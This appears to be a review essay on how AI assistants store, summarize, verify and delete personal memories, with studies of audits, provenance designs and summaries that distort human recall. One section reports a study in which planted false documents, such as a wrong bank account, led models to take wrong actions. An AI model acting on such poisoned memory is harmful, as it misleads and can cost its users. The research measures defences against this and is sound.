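Duranti and Preston explain that the first InterPARES project took the viewpoint of the institution preserving records, and the second took the viewpoint of the person or body creating them. ISO 15489 deals with current business records and allows authorized changes. Archivists also don't insist that people keep everything. An InterPARES brochure tells readers to delete files that have no long-term value to them. Mukk and colleagues go further and suggest that some personal material should disappear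 after a time, since forgetting can protect people.

So the assistant has a duty to preserve Maya's records, but she stays free to edit and destroy them. The hard part is deciding what trace a deletion should leave. If she deletes a note about her health, a log entry reading "deleted: note about possible penicillin allergy" keeps the information she wanted removed, so her right to delete has to limit the archivist's wish for a full history.

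Another difficulty is that InterPARES presumes records are authentic if their creator relies on them in the ordinary course of business. That is sensible in an office, where several people use the same ledger and someone is likely to complain about a wrong figure, but Maya may be the only reader of hers. If an assistant changes 250 to 350 and she goes on using the file, her reliance seems to confirm the figure, even though she never noticed the change. InterPARES does ask for further evidence when records are electronic, because they are so easy to alter. If an assistant can edit the files, that evidence would have to include a log that the model can't rewrite.

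Classifying records also takes work. Organizations employ people to do it, but almost nobody will fill in a dozen fields for "Tom paid 250." A phone can fill in the account, the dates and the edit history automatically, while the subject and the link to the loan require judgment. A model could propose them, but its proposals would also be derived entries, which can be wrong.

### A summary as a finding aid

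Archives summarize a collection in a finding aid, which describes who made the collection, what it covers, how it is arranged and where to look for particular records. Archivists write finding aids to help people use collections too large to read through, and readers don't cite them in place of the records they list. By this analogy, an assistant's summary is legitimate as long as it leads back to the records and doesn't replace them. This view has the advantage of allowing compression, which assistants need.

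However, people often consult an assistant to avoid reading records, whereas they consult a finding aid to find them. Public archives now face this problem too. The Historical Archives of the European Parliament offer an assistant, built on Anthropic's Claude, that answers questions and gives references to documents. The archives announced on their website that they "now speak directly to citizens." Luxembourg's national library suggests that users of its own assistant ask it to summarize what happened on 1 January 1944. A finding aid would only locate documents from that day, while saying what happened is the job of a historian, who would ask who wrote the documents and what nobody wrote down. In internal training materials for a pilot at the US National Archives, the assistant described itself as an "Expert Archivist", which dismayed some of the staff.

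Helping someone find a record and interpreting it are just as easy to confuse with personal records. "You have two notes about Tom's loan" helps Maya find the notes, while "Tom owes you £150" interprets them. Maya often wants the interpretation, but it becomes risky when the notes are no longer available or when the model answering her has only the summary in its prompt. The software would therefore need to fetch the notes before the model relies on the summary.

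Family papers raise a further problem because software adds to them as well as describing them. Phones group photographs by face and assemble albums for anniversaries, and some apps turn a still portrait of a dead relative into a short film. The film shows a smile that no camera recorded, and if it sits unlabeled in the same folder as the portrait, a grandchild may take both for evidence. Mukk and colleagues want personal tools to "assist in the caretaking of memory, not replace it with AI." The rule about separate makers would let the family keep the film if they marked it as the app's work.

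For Maya's health notes, a finding aid might read:

> There are three notes about health. The note from 3 February lists a possible penicillin allergy, according to Dr Osei, and a test that was booked. The note from 20 February reads "Allergy test negative" but doesn't name the substance. An undated note reads "Severe peanut allergy. Tell every restaurant."

This is less fluent than "A test in February ruled out an allergy," but someone using it to book dinner would know to mention peanuts. It is also hardly shorter than the notes. With several thousand notes, the assistant would have to leave out most of the detail, and it would again have to guess what Maya will need when choosing what to mention.

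## Memory designs that keep the original within reach

A finding aid for Maya's health notes is useful only while software can open the three notes it lists. In 2026, several research groups built memory systems that meet this condition. These systems keep the source records unaltered and store everything derived from them in a separate layer. That layer links back to the records, and the software can correct or rebuild it.

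### The store and the layer above it

The lower layer is an append-only store, so software can add to it but can't overwrite what it already holds. If Maya corrects the loan from £400 to £450, the store keeps the old note and adds the new version after it. *Eywa* (Joshi, 2026) describes a memory system of this kind. The user's original messages never change. The software can add links between facts and messages but can't change existing ones, though it may revise or retire the facts themselves.

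Joshi treats extracted facts as an index to the messages, so mistakes can be repaired. If extraction turned "maybe allergy" into "allergic to penicillin", a later and perhaps better model can reread the February notes and replace the entry. *ESAA-Conversational* (2026), which describes a memory layer for coding agents, treats search indexes and generated summaries the same way. Software can rebuild them from the log, so a faulty one does no lasting damage.

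*ChronoMem* (2026) adds a way to undo changes to the memory. Its software logs every write as a numbered event e and saves snapshots of the whole memory. Version j is the state that the first t_j events produce:

S(v_j) = snap(e_1, …, e_{t_j}).

A user can ask in ordinary words for an earlier version of the memory, and the software picks the version that fits the request and restores it. Maya could restore the version from before an assistant merged her two allergy notes. She would lose access to any good entries made since then unless the software added them again.

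### One complete entry

Here is a full derived entry for Maya's third note. Its fields combine the designs in this section with the dates and makers that archivists ask for. No single system uses exactly these fields.

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Entry and version | Entry 17, version 1 |
| Text | On 9 March, Maya wrote that she was leaning towards quitting, was tired, and was not deciding that month. |
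| Exact passage | "Leaning towards quitting. Tired. Not deciding this month." |
| Location | Note 3, version 1, characters 1–57 |
| Speaker | Maya |
| Stated or inferred | Stated |
| Left open | What she might quit |
| Date written | 9 March |
| Date stored | 5 August |
| Valid from | 9 March |
| Valid until | Unknown; "this month" ended on 31 March |
| Status | Active, but check before treating as current |
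| Related notes | None found |
| Made by | Name and version of the model, with the instructions it received |
| Approved by Maya | Not yet |
| Who may see it | Maya |
| Earlier versions | None |

The entry's text keeps the doubt because Kwon found that some models ignore a warning label attached to a confident sentence. The mark "stated" applies only to what Maya wrote. If the assistant guesses that she meant her job, it should make a second entry, "Maya may have been thinking of leaving her job", marked "inferred" and linked to the same note. The software can then withdraw the guess without changing the statement.

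The dates of validity let software search by period. In Eywa, a fact f matches a question about the period from t_start to t_end if

f.valid_from ≤ t_end, and f.valid_until is empty or f.valid_until ≥ t_start.

An empty end date therefore keeps a fact in force indefinitely. A question about October would still bring up Maya's leaning from March, so the entry also needs a status. When she writes in September about her first week at the new place, the software should add version 2 of the entry, with the status "superseded" and a link to the September note. The text and the passage stay the same, since she did write those words in March. A person or program still has to notice that the September note is connected to the March entry, and most models did this poorly in the tests of unstated changes.

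The location includes the note's version because Maya can edit the note. The entry "Tom still owes £150" depends on a loan of £400, so it should be recalculated if she corrects the loan to £450. *MemShift* (2026) reports that only one existing memory format can record the version of a source document. In that format, the field is optional, and no rule invalidates an entry when its source changes.

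Dates also let software arrange the same entries in more than one way. *Can LLM Agents Organize Their Own Memory?* (2026) describes a system in which the model writes only topic pages, where statements include the time of the event and references to the source messages. Ordinary software then generates a timeline and a list of recent entries from those pages.

The entry is many times longer than the note. The fields most likely to be wrong are the ones that need a model's judgment: the text, the mark, what the note leaves open, and the links to other notes.

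### Checks before an entry goes in

A link can lead to a real passage that doesn't support the entry. The system in *Proactive Memory for Event-Driven LLM Agents* (2026) therefore accepts a daily summary only if its citations lead to real events and those events support its facts. Eywa makes a similar check on each candidate fact. A fact passes if

V = V_support ∧ V_hard ∧ V_subject ∧ V_act

is true, which requires all four parts to hold. The wording must overlap with the source. Dates, amounts, quotations and similar details must match it exactly. The person must appear in the source or among the people already known to the system. Finally, any negation or uncertainty must survive.

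"Tom paid 350" would fail the second check. "Maya plans to quit" should fail the fourth, provided that the software recognizes "leaning towards" as uncertain. But "Tom paid £400" might pass every check if the software compared it with both notes about the loan, because its name, verb and amount all appear in them. In an audit, the checks rejected 11 of 132 candidate facts, usually for too little overlap or an invented detail. The checks therefore catch some bad entries, but this count doesn't show how many they miss. Joshi points out that they also can't detect a false statement by the user.

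Some candidate memories shouldn't become entries. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) reports that researchers have studied the other stages of memory more than the decision whether to write an entry, and that no criterion for that decision is in wide use. *When Not to Write Memory* (Qi, Xu and Li, 2026) proposes one for agents that learn lessons from their own work. Its system, GovMem, is based on the observation that repetition isn't evidence. If three summaries describe Maya as anxious and all three derive from one guess, they add no support for that guess.

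GovMem first groups similar claims and traces where each came from. Claims that share a source, a prompt or a tool don't count as independent support. GovMem then looks for evidence against each claim and for limits on where it applies, and adds the claim to memory, rejects it, or sends it to a person for review. In artificial tests, storing whatever was repeated most often filled memory with entries of which 59.7% should not have been there. GovMem reduced this to 4.0% and sent 15% of candidate claims to review.

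The results on 120 candidates from the researchers' own projects are less flattering. The figures are percentages.

| Rule | Stored entries that were wrong | Candidates sent to a person | Good entries stored automatically |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check source and scope | 37.1 | 4.2 | 98.5 |
| Let GPT-5.5 judge | 9.7 | 37.5 | 97.0 |
| Review everything without independent support | 3.3 | 49.2 | 88.1 |
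| GovMem | 3.2 | 69.2 | 44.8 |

The simple rule in the third row did as well as GovMem on errors, required less work from people, and stored far more good entries. Qi and colleagues acknowledge this and present GovMem mainly as a diagnostic tool.

They also had two people review 133 candidates from other coding agents' logs, and none was safe to store automatically. Eleven had passed an earlier check for verification, but the supposed proof was usually routine test output, a file listing or the agent's own commentary. The researchers had picked these candidates partly because they looked suspicious, so the result doesn't mean that coding logs contain nothing worth remembering, but it does show how easily text that resembles evidence can be mistaken for it.

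Maya is unlikely to review half of all candidates. *memorywire* (2026), a common format for memory operations, offers a partial solution. It lets software hold a request to remember, forget or merge until a reviewer has seen exactly what would change. An optional feature approves a type of change automatically after enough consistent decisions by the reviewer. This saves effort, but a reviewer who had approved twenty harmless merges might never see a later one that combined a penicillin test with a peanut allergy.

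When the original notes are kept, much less is lost by leaving an entry out of memory. An assistant can leave out "Maya is anxious" or even "Maya is thinking of quitting" and still find the notes if she asks. The threshold for adding an entry can therefore be higher than in the extraction prompts that warn the model against missing anything.

### When to open the originals

TierMem, which Zhu and colleagues built to get past the write-before-query barrier, decides for each question whether the model reads the original notes or relies on summaries. Reading the notes every time would cancel the time and money that summaries save, but the links to the notes are useless if the model never follows them.

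TierMem stores conversations as fixed pages of about 1,000 tokens. When a page is full, a model writes short summaries of it, and the software links them to the page. When a question comes in, the software retrieves the most relevant summaries, and a small router model then decides whether they are enough. If they are, the answering model uses only the summaries. Otherwise the software opens the linked pages, and if those don't answer the question, it searches the other pages, for at most three rounds in all.

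To train the router, the team had a system answer each practice question twice, once from summaries and once from the originals. A judging model compared the answers. If the summary's answer was correct and complete, the right decision was to answer at once. If only the originals gave a correct answer, it was to open them. The router first learned to imitate decisions by GPT-5, and then practiced with the reward

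R = R_acc − λ_cost R_cost − λ_waste R_waste,

which rises with correct answers and falls with the cost of opening pages, with an extra penalty for opening them needlessly. The team wanted it to open the originals whenever a summary lacked a negation, an exact value or the name of the person who had said something, if the question depended on it.

In one example, the system was asked which books Joanna had recommended to Nate. The summaries recorded that she had recommended a fantasy series, but not its title. The router detected that the title was missing, and the system found it in the original conversation.

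These are the results on the two tests of conversational memory. Accuracy is the share of answers that a judging model marked correct. The token counts include the tokens the router processes.

| Test and method | Accuracy | Input tokens per question | Seconds per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoCoMo, summaries only | 0.755 | 260 | 1.2 |
| LoCoMo, always originals | 0.873 | 7,398 | 17.2 |
| LoCoMo, router | 0.851 | 3,980 | 6.8 |
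| LongMemEval, summaries only | 0.678 | 380 | 5.4 |
| LongMemEval, always originals | 0.808 | 7,298 | 13.6 |
| LongMemEval, router | 0.752 | 4,895 | 10.0 |

On LoCoMo, the router recovered 81% of the accuracy that summaries had lost. The paper reports a 54.1% saving in input tokens, but that leaves out the 584 tokens per question that the router reads. With those included, the saving is 46%. On LongMemEval, the router recovered only 57% of the loss and saved 33% of the tokens.

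The weakest result on LongMemEval was on questions about facts that had changed. Accuracy on these was 75.6% with the summaries alone, 84.6% with the originals, and 74.4% with the router. An outdated summary can look complete, which gives the router no obvious signal to open the originals. For example, the entry "possible penicillin allergy" in the summary of Maya's notes seems to answer a question about penicillin. Even following a link to the page with the first note would lead to the test result only if both notes were on that page. Linking an entry to every note it depends on would help more than a better router.

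Links improved the answers. When the software had to search all the pages without them, accuracy on the questions that the router sent to the originals fell from 81.7% to 77.5%. The router caught 71.7% of the LoCoMo questions that only the originals could answer, but it often accepted summaries that didn't contain the answer. Zhu and colleagues' two analyses of its mistakes give different totals for this error, 96 of 378 difficult cases in one and 148 of 431 in the other.

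After opening the originals, TierMem can save what it found. A model takes the facts that the original pages supported, looks up related summaries, and then adds a new summary, updates an old one or does nothing. Each new summary links to those pages. The team turned this feature off for the main tests and tried it separately by asking the same 1,540 questions three times. By the third round, TierMem answered 1,224 questions from summaries alone, up from 932, average token use had fallen by 38%, and accuracy was still 85%. Real users rarely repeat all their questions, so their token use would fall less.

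The router is a poor safeguard for standing instructions such as "Tell every restaurant", because nothing in a request like "Book a table for Friday" shows that an instruction is missing. Copying the exact note into every relevant prompt would be safer.

### Exact words in a limited space

Li, Banerjee and Che (2026), in *EMBER*, consider an assistant that can't return to the full history when a question arrives. Their system keeps a selection of verbatim excerpts, whose total length may not exceed a budget B. With S for the stored excerpts and M for newly proposed ones, the memory after each piece of conversation is

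S_t = BudgetUpdate(S_{t−1}, M_t; B), with |S_t| ≤ B.

A model called the writer selects the excerpts and gives each one a title, the names involved, and search keys that a future question might match. It can insert a new excerpt, merge it with an old one, overwrite an old one, or skip the passage. Software rejects any excerpt that doesn't come from the source or doesn't fit the budget. When a user later asks a question, a model turns it into one to three short searches, selects from the ten best matches, and passes the selected excerpts unchanged to the answering model.

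The hard part is learning what to keep before the question is known. EMBER's training lets the writer process a whole conversation, then reveals a question and rewards the writer according to the answer:

R = Q(0.45 + 0.25E + 0.15L + 0.10P + 0.05W) − 0.2 · max(0, |S| − B)/B.

Q measures the quality of the answer, E how much of the needed evidence survived, L how high it ranked in the search, P how little irrelevant material came with it, and W whether the writer's actions were valid. Because Q multiplies the other four, preserving evidence earns nothing if the answer is wrong. The last term penalizes going over budget.

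The main test used LongMemEval's conversations with a budget of 8,192 tokens. F1 measures, on a scale from 0 to 1, how much the words of an answer overlap with those of the correct answer.

| Method | Needed evidence kept | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries only | – | 0.116 |
| TierMem, limited to the budget | 12% | 0.177 |
| EMBER | 32% | 0.302 |
| Ideal selection, using the answer key | 100% | 0.450 |
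| TierMem with all originals | 100% | 0.454 |

EMBER clearly beat the other methods that had to work within the budget. A smaller version with only 512 tokens scored 0.241, higher than any of those methods did with sixteen times as many tokens. Without its search keys, EMBER kept almost as much evidence, but the share that reached the answering model fell from 31% to 22%.

Still, EMBER lost about two thirds of the evidence. Excerpts keep Maya's exact words, but they can mislead if the note that qualifies them is left out, such as the negative allergy test. Overwriting an excerpt also permanently deletes the earlier wording. When one memory had to serve five different questions, EMBER kept on average only about 3% of the evidence for the question it served worst.

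The comparison with TierMem supports keeping all the original personal notes where possible. Li and colleagues set the limit because reading text takes a lot of computation, while storing it takes few resources. Their excerpts could also replace the summaries in TierMem's upper layer, with the full notes below. The model would then usually read Maya's own words, and the software could still open the rest. Neither team tested that combination.

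### What is stored and what the assistant may state

Even with a perfect store, the answering model can make something up. *Stored Is Not Supported* (He and Yu, 2026) separates what an assistant has in memory from what it may assert about a person. The paper's design gives every stored item a role in one of three groups. Grounded items are recorded events and reports from an identified speaker. Derived items are calculations, interpretations and beliefs the system has adopted. Unverified items include retrieved text, guesses and information from the model's training.

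Software can create a new item from old ones, but it never changes the old ones. If any item that a new one depends on is unverified, the new one can't become an event or a report. Maya's "Leaning towards quitting" is a report by Maya. A guess that she is anxious stays a guess, however many summaries repeat it. For claims that need more than one source, He and Yu trace items u and v back to their original sources, or roots. The two are independent only if

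Roots(u) ≠ ∅, Roots(v) ≠ ∅ and Roots(u) ∩ Roots(v) = ∅,

so two summaries of the same note count once.

Before the assistant sends an answer, software splits the draft into separate statements about the user and looks up the support for each one. It marks each statement "supported", "unknown" or "unavailable", and flags conflicting, outdated and withheld records. For Maya, the results might look like this.

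| Question | Result | Permitted answer |
|---|---|---|
| Did Maya lend Tom money? | Supported | "You noted on 14 May that you lent Tom £400." |
| In October, is she thinking of quitting? | Unknown, outdated record | "In March you wrote that you were leaning towards quitting." |
| Is she allergic to shellfish? | Unknown | "Your notes don't mention it." |
| Tom asks whether she has a health problem | Unknown, withheld | The same reply as if there were no record |
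| What did a deleted note contain? | Unavailable | "That record is no longer available," if the rules allow even this |

The shellfish answer matters most for safety, because the assistant should not say Maya has no shellfish allergy just because no note mentions one. A statement passes only if it exactly matches a supported claim, is current or carries a date, and may be shown to the recipient. Otherwise the software either blocks it or has the model revise it and checks the new draft from the beginning. "You decided to quit in March" would fail because no stored claim matches "decided".

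If a source turns out to be wrong, the software also withdraws the claims that depended on it, unless a claim still has at least one complete set of sources. In He and Yu's design, withdrawn claims stay in the history, so a reader can still find out why an earlier answer was wrong.

They tested the rules on 24 cases they wrote themselves, 19 with an unsafe statement and 5 with a supported one. A memory without roles let through all 19 unsafe statements, and one with simple source tags let through 18. The full rules let through no unsafe statement without a qualification and released all five supported statements. This shows that the program follows its rules, but the test used no language model, and the statements were already in structured form. Recognizing every claim about Maya in a fluent paragraph is harder, especially when the claim is only implied, as in "Now that you've made up your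 mind".

Some of the cases also required two independent sources. That rule would be far too strict for private notes, since Maya recorded her peanut allergy only once. A personal assistant would have to accept a single statement by the user and apply the two-source rule only to its own conclusions.

### Models that ignore the marks

He and Yu's rules run in software because a model may ignore a mark in its prompt. *Ask, Forget, Repair* (Motwani, 2026) measured how often current models do so. Each of six models worked as an office assistant through 60 simulated sessions and read documents containing false information, such as a wrong bank account. In the first condition, memory had no marks. In the second, marks showed the model which entries came from an untrusted document. In the third, software also prevented the model from acting on those entries without the user's approval. The table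 shows the percentage of false items that later led to a wrong action.

| Model | No marks | Marks shown | Marks enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 93 | 67 | 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 43 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 41 | 1 | 0 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 28 | 15 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 23 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Four of the six models respected the marks almost perfectly. These results are much better than Kwon's with older models, although the tasks differ. When a trusted and an untrusted entry were both available and the model used one, all six models chose the trusted one in all 990 cases. The failures came when no trusted entry was available. The remaining 5% for Llama with enforcement came from a simulated user who approved one in ten false items.

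When there were no false documents, enforcement lowered the share of requests that the assistants completed correctly without involving the user from between 89% and 100% to 86%. Each true fact from an outside document required about one exchange with the user, after which the software stored the answer as the user's own statement. Checking with the user this often seems reasonable for a bank account but excessive for a film recommendation.

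Showing the marks without further rules hurt some models even more. When the software merged a user's statement with an untrusted entry on the same subject, the merged entry took the lower level of trust and later expired. Claude Sonnet 5.5 asked the user for a detail 130 times, and 55 of those requests were for something the user had already supplied. A personal memory could fail in the same way if it merged "severe peanut allergy", which Maya stated, with "may dislike nuts", which a model inferred. Stated and inferred entries should therefore stay separate even when they agree.

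Recorded sources also made repair possible. When Motwani withdrew the false documents at the end of each run, 67% to 93% of the false items saved in memories without sources remained, because nothing connected them to the documents. None remained in memories that recorded sources. The study didn't measure how many true entries disappeared along with the false ones. Real use would also be harder, because the study's false documents were simple and its user always knew the right answer.

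### Storage, time and privacy

Saving space is a weak reason to discard the originals of most people's written records. Ten thousand notes of 500 characters take up about 5 megabytes, less than many single photographs. Version history multiplies that, particularly if the software saves complete snapshots, and recordings and videos need far more room.

Delay is a more serious problem. TierMem needed 17 seconds to answer from the originals on LoCoMo, which is too long for a simple question in conversation. An assistant could answer quickly from summaries and offer to check the originals, or check them first only when a mistake would matter, as with food, medicine or money.

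Privacy is the strongest objection to keeping everything. A store of all the originals would contain the three health notes that Claude's default setting keeps out of memory, and information about Tom's debt, which he never agreed to have recorded. Li and colleagues warn that selective memories can also preserve sensitive or outdated material, but a complete archive exposes more if someone breaks into it. The links add to the exposure by showing which private notes led to which conclusions.

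Access rules can limit this, but a refusal may itself reveal something. If Tom asked Maya's assistant about her health and it replied that he wasn't allowed to see those records, he would learn that they exist. This is why He and Yu allow the software to give the same reply whether a record is withheld or absent. That reply protects Maya's privacy from Tom, but the assistant shouldn't give it to Maya herself, because she needs to know what the assistant has kept.

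An append-only store also seems to rule out deletion, a conflict Joshi avoids by letting the user erase a message but forbidding software to rewrite it. Erasing the message from every summary, index and snapshot is harder. *MemShift* found that a log of what the model read only approximates what an entry depends on, so deletion based on even careful provenance records can leave behind something Maya wanted gone.

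## What the owner can notice, correct and delete

Many safeguards against a faulty memory depend on Maya to approve an entry, answer a question about Tom, or object to a wrong line in a summary. She is the natural person to ask because she wrote the notes and was there when things happened. But she may read the summary months later, and it can change what she remembers.

### How a wrong summary affects memory

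Sim, Eiger and Kohno (2026), in *AI-Enabled Human Memory Manipulation*, studied this with two animated clips. In both, a red car approaches an intersection, turns and hits a pedestrian. The clips differ mainly in the road sign, which is a stop sign in one and a yield sign in the other.

SmarterArticles' *AI Summaries Rewrite Memory* (2026) reports that the team first checked how well AI models describe the clips. The team asked ChatGPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small and older Google model, to summarize each clip factually and neutrally, five times per model. Nineteen of the 20 summaries left out the collision. Each summary contained 7 to 21 mistakes, and 12 summaries added things that weren't in the clip, such as extra pedestrians. The test used only two clips and one prompt, so these numbers don't give a general error rate. Describing a video is also probably harder for a model than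 summarizing a few written notes.

In the second part of the study, 331 participants each watched one clip, came back 24 to 48 hours later, read a summary of it, and answered 12 two-option questions. Some summaries named the right sign and others the wrong one. The researchers planted the wrong sign by editing AI-written text, so this part shows how people respond to one plausible error. It doesn't test whether they would notice if a summary left out the collision.

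Among people who read an accurate summary, 83.6% chose the right sign, compared with 44.8% of those who read a misleading one. The odds of a right answer were about six times as high with the accurate summary. Most people remembered at least part of the scene, since 96.6% knew whether it took place by day or night.

A rough model helps to interpret these percentages. Suppose a share r of people remember the sign whatever they read, a share f take their answer from the summary, and the remaining share g guess and are right half the time. Then

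r + f + g/2 = 0.836 and r + g/2 = 0.448.

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives f = 0.388, and since the three shares add up to 1, g = 0.328 and r = 0.284. On these assumptions, 39% of people took their answer from the summary, and only 28% remembered the sign well enough to contradict it.

The model doesn't show whether the 39% had ever known the right answer. Someone who never noticed the sign would also have relied on the summary, so the scores don't prove that the summary overwrote a memory. Either way, Maya would accept the wrong line.

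Participants accepted the error equally often whether they were told that an AI or a person had written the summary, according to Neuroscience News' *Flawed AI Summaries Distort Eyewitness Memory* (2026). Those who trusted AI less were no less likely to accept it.

*First Impressions* (2026) suggests why distrust offers so little protection. Participants made decisions with the help of user reviews and AI summaries. They mostly said they preferred the reviews, but the AI summary was the more influential source about twice as often as they ranked it that way. It often influenced people who had marked it as unhelpful. Such readers already believe that AI can make mistakes, so they would learn nothing new from a warning that says so.

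A wrong line may also weaken a person's memory of the accurate material around it. Pat Pataranutaporn of the MIT Media Lab led an experiment in which people read an article and then either read an AI summary of it or discussed it with a chatbot. For half of them, the AI mixed false points in with the true ones. They then answered ten questions about the article's key points and five about the misinformation, according to PsyPost. Deccan Herald reports that people who received the misleading version also remembered less of the real information and were less confident in what they did recall. "People don't usually question their own memory," Pataranutaporn said in an article republished by the MIT Media Lab.

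Pictures can have a similar effect. In another experiment, 200 people looked at 24 images, including personal ones such as wedding photos. A few minutes later they saw either the same images again or versions that AI had altered or turned into short videos. *Synthetic Human Memories* (2024) concludes that AI-edited images and videos can implant false memories. An app that improves a family photo and overwrites the original could therefore change both the evidence and the memory that might have exposed the change.

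Maya will remember some things much better than a road sign in a cartoon. A summary is unlikely to persuade her that she can eat peanuts. It could more easily mislead her about whether Tom paid 250 or 350, or how firmly she was thinking of quitting in March. Months will have passed, rather than two days, and she will usually read the summary just before she needs the information. In 1978 experiments with slides of a similar accident, Elizabeth Loftus and colleagues found that misleading information did more damage when people received it just before a memory test than right after the event.

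Unlike the participants, who had to answer from memory, the owner can open the note. If the assistant shows "Tom paid 250" next to its own sentence, she can check that sentence against something the summary hasn't influenced. Showing the note before the summary would help even more.

### What users can see of an assistant's memory

Maya can correct a stored entry only if she knows it exists. *FORGETMENOT* (Jarin, Le and Markopoulou, 2026) compared what five assistants stored about people with what the assistants showed those people. The researchers invented two people with 83 personal details each, from diet and job history to illnesses and passport numbers. In June and July 2026, software playing these people mentioned the details in ordinary conversations, such as when asking for help with a task, and never asked the assistant to remember anything. The details were unusual so that an assistant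 could hardly guess them.

The researchers then deleted the conversations, which left the memory as the only source, and looked for the details in three ways. They opened the page that displays the memory, if the product had one, asked "What do you remember about me?", and asked about each detail separately. The table shows the percentage of the 83 details that each method found. The last column is calculated from the gaps the researchers report.

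| Product | On the memory page | In answer to the general question | In answer to specific questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 39.8 | 31.3 | 71.1 |
| Gemini | 0 | 16.9 | 30.1 |
| Copilot | 0 | 18.1 | 34.9 |
| Claude | 25.3 | 6.0 | 25.3 |

ChatGPT's page showed little more than half of what it could recall. Claude's page showed as many details as its answers to specific questions did. The general question brought out less than a quarter as many, so Claude users learn much more from the page. The fifth assistant, the companion app Replika, showed most of what it stored. The audit covered only free accounts and two invented people, and it tested Microsoft's consumer Copilot, not the 365 version used in offices.

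Specific questions worked best, but the researchers knew what to ask. Maya could ask about her allergies, but she probably wouldn't think to ask whether the assistant had recorded that she has money problems. The audit looked only for details that the invented people had disclosed, so it doesn't show how many unsupported conclusions the memory pages leave out.

People also create memory entries without meaning to. In a second set of accounts, the invented people pasted in emails and documents containing phrases such as "remember this", then asked for a summary or a rewrite. The share of details Copilot stored rose from 40% to 65%, and Claude's rose from 31% to 47%. Personal notes often contain such phrases. If Maya pasted in "Remember to ask Tom for the rest" to have it reworded, an assistant might mistake her reminder to herself for an instruction to store it.

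Google has since given Gemini its own Memory summary page. *How to see and delete what Gemini knows about you* (Ellis, 2026), published by Android Authority in November, describes how it works. When the user opens the settings, Gemini generates an overview of what it has recorded about them, including their home, health, interests and preferences. The overview draws on connected apps as well as chats. The user can edit the text directly or type an instruction into a box. Google says only US subscribers have the feature, but Ellis could use it on the web from another country with a free account.

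The overview is a clear improvement on an empty page, but a model writes it on request, so it can omit or reword entries like any other summary. It may also not be in the user's language. Ellis told Gemini in Afrikaans about having two cats, and the fact appeared on the page in English.

Neither Ellis nor Jarin and colleagues describe a page that shows the user's original words beside the stored summary. Claude can link to old conversations when it searches them, but that search is separate from its memory. On a page without the original, Maya would see "Maya wants to leave her job" and have to decide from memory whether she had said that, a judgment that a wrong summary distorts. If the next line showed her original words, "Leaning towards quitting. Tired. Not deciding this month.", she would only have to compare the two.

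### Why a deleted fact can survive

Suppose Maya finds "possible penicillin allergy" in an assistant's memory and deletes it. The same information may still be in the note she shared, a profile a model wrote from several entries, the search index, and later conversations where the assistant repeated it. A background process that rereads those conversations could recreate the entry.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents*, measured how much survives in one kind of copy, the summary. They hid invented codes such as "XQ7-VIOLET-3829" in conversation histories, where a simulated user mentioned them as a private token. The memory system kept the original text and a summary of its key facts. The team then deleted the codes in several ways and tried to get the model to reveal them. Their measure is

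residue = max(R_original, R_summary),

where R is the share of codes that a questioner can still recover from that layer of the memory. Taking the larger of the two makes sense because one surviving copy is enough to reveal a secret. These are the results for 50 histories, in percent:

| What the software cleaned | Gemma 3 12B | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 21 | 20 |
| Only the original text | 21 | 22 |
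| The original and the summary | 0 | 0 |

Deleting only the original made no difference. The rate was only about 20% because most summaries had never included the code. Three methods of cleaning the summary worked equally well: writing a new one from the cleaned text, removing the code from every layer, and replacing it everywhere with "[REDACTED]".

The zeros are encouraging but apply to an easy case, since a code is either present or absent and software can search for it. Maya's penicillin note could survive as "ask about antibiotics before prescribing", which shares no words with the original, so a search would miss it. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their test can't detect paraphrases. Both models are also small or old, but the problem comes from the number of copies, which a better model wouldn't change.

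### Asking an assistant to forget

Many people would simply tell the assistant to forget something. *Can Agents Forget When Asked?* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 135 such requests in 50 long simulated conversations. Users asked the assistant to forget a single fact, a combination of facts, a whole subject such as everything medical, or a period of time. They also asked it to replace a fact, or to forget something they had never said but that it could infer from other facts.

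A system that stored nothing would score perfectly on such a test. The researchers therefore made a second version of each conversation, with small talk in place of the request to forget, and gave credit for forgetting only if the system recalled the fact in that version. They also checked whether the system kept unrelated facts, whether it could learn a new fact of the same kind, and whether five indirect approaches, such as role play, could bring the old fact back.

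The best system passed all the checks on two of the 135 requests (1.5%), and most systems did so on none. But the rule is strict. A request to forget one fact involves about eleven questions, so a system that got each one right 80% of the time would pass only about 9% of these requests (0.8¹¹) if its mistakes were independent. The separate scores, given as percentages, are more informative. LangMem and Mem0 are again add-ons for developers.

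| System and model | Requested facts forgotten | Other facts kept | Old facts not extracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mem0, GPT-5.6 Luna | 8.5 | 80.0 | 4.7 |
| LangMem, GPT-5.6 Luna | 37.9 | 20.0 | 25.6 |
| LangMem, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 40.6 | 74.0 | 35.7 |
| Whole conversation in the prompt, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 53.6 | 46.0 | 32.9 |

Mem0 mostly failed to act on requests to forget. LangMem with GPT-5.6 Luna forgot more, but it also deleted facts that no request had mentioned, such as a street address. Those deletions explain only part of its low score for keeping other facts. It had stored only about half of the facts it was later asked to forget, and had probably missed many of the others too. When the model had the whole conversation in its prompt, nothing was deleted, and it tended to answer "I don't have that information." to unrelated questions as well.

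Requests to replace a fact went better. With the two stronger models, every system gave the new value at least 62% of the time. But the old value usually remained in memory, and no system withheld it in more than 30.5% of attempts to extract it. If Maya corrects the loan from £400 to £450, she may be glad that the assistant still knows the earlier figure, but if she replaces her old address because a former partner knows it, she probably wants it gone.

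Asking in conversation is therefore a poor way to delete anything. Mao and colleagues found the same with agents that keep their own notes. The controls on a memory page should be more reliable, because software carries out the deletion without a model having to recognize the request.

Even those controls didn't always work in the audit by Jarin and colleagues. After the first round of questions, they deleted everything each product let users delete, waited 48 hours, and asked about each detail again. The table shows the percentage of answers that contained the right detail.

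| Product | After deleting only the chats | After deleting chats and memory |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 35.0 | 26.7 |
| Gemini | 10.3 | 0.0 |
| Copilot | 24.8 | 23.8 |
| Claude | 10.1 | 0.6 |

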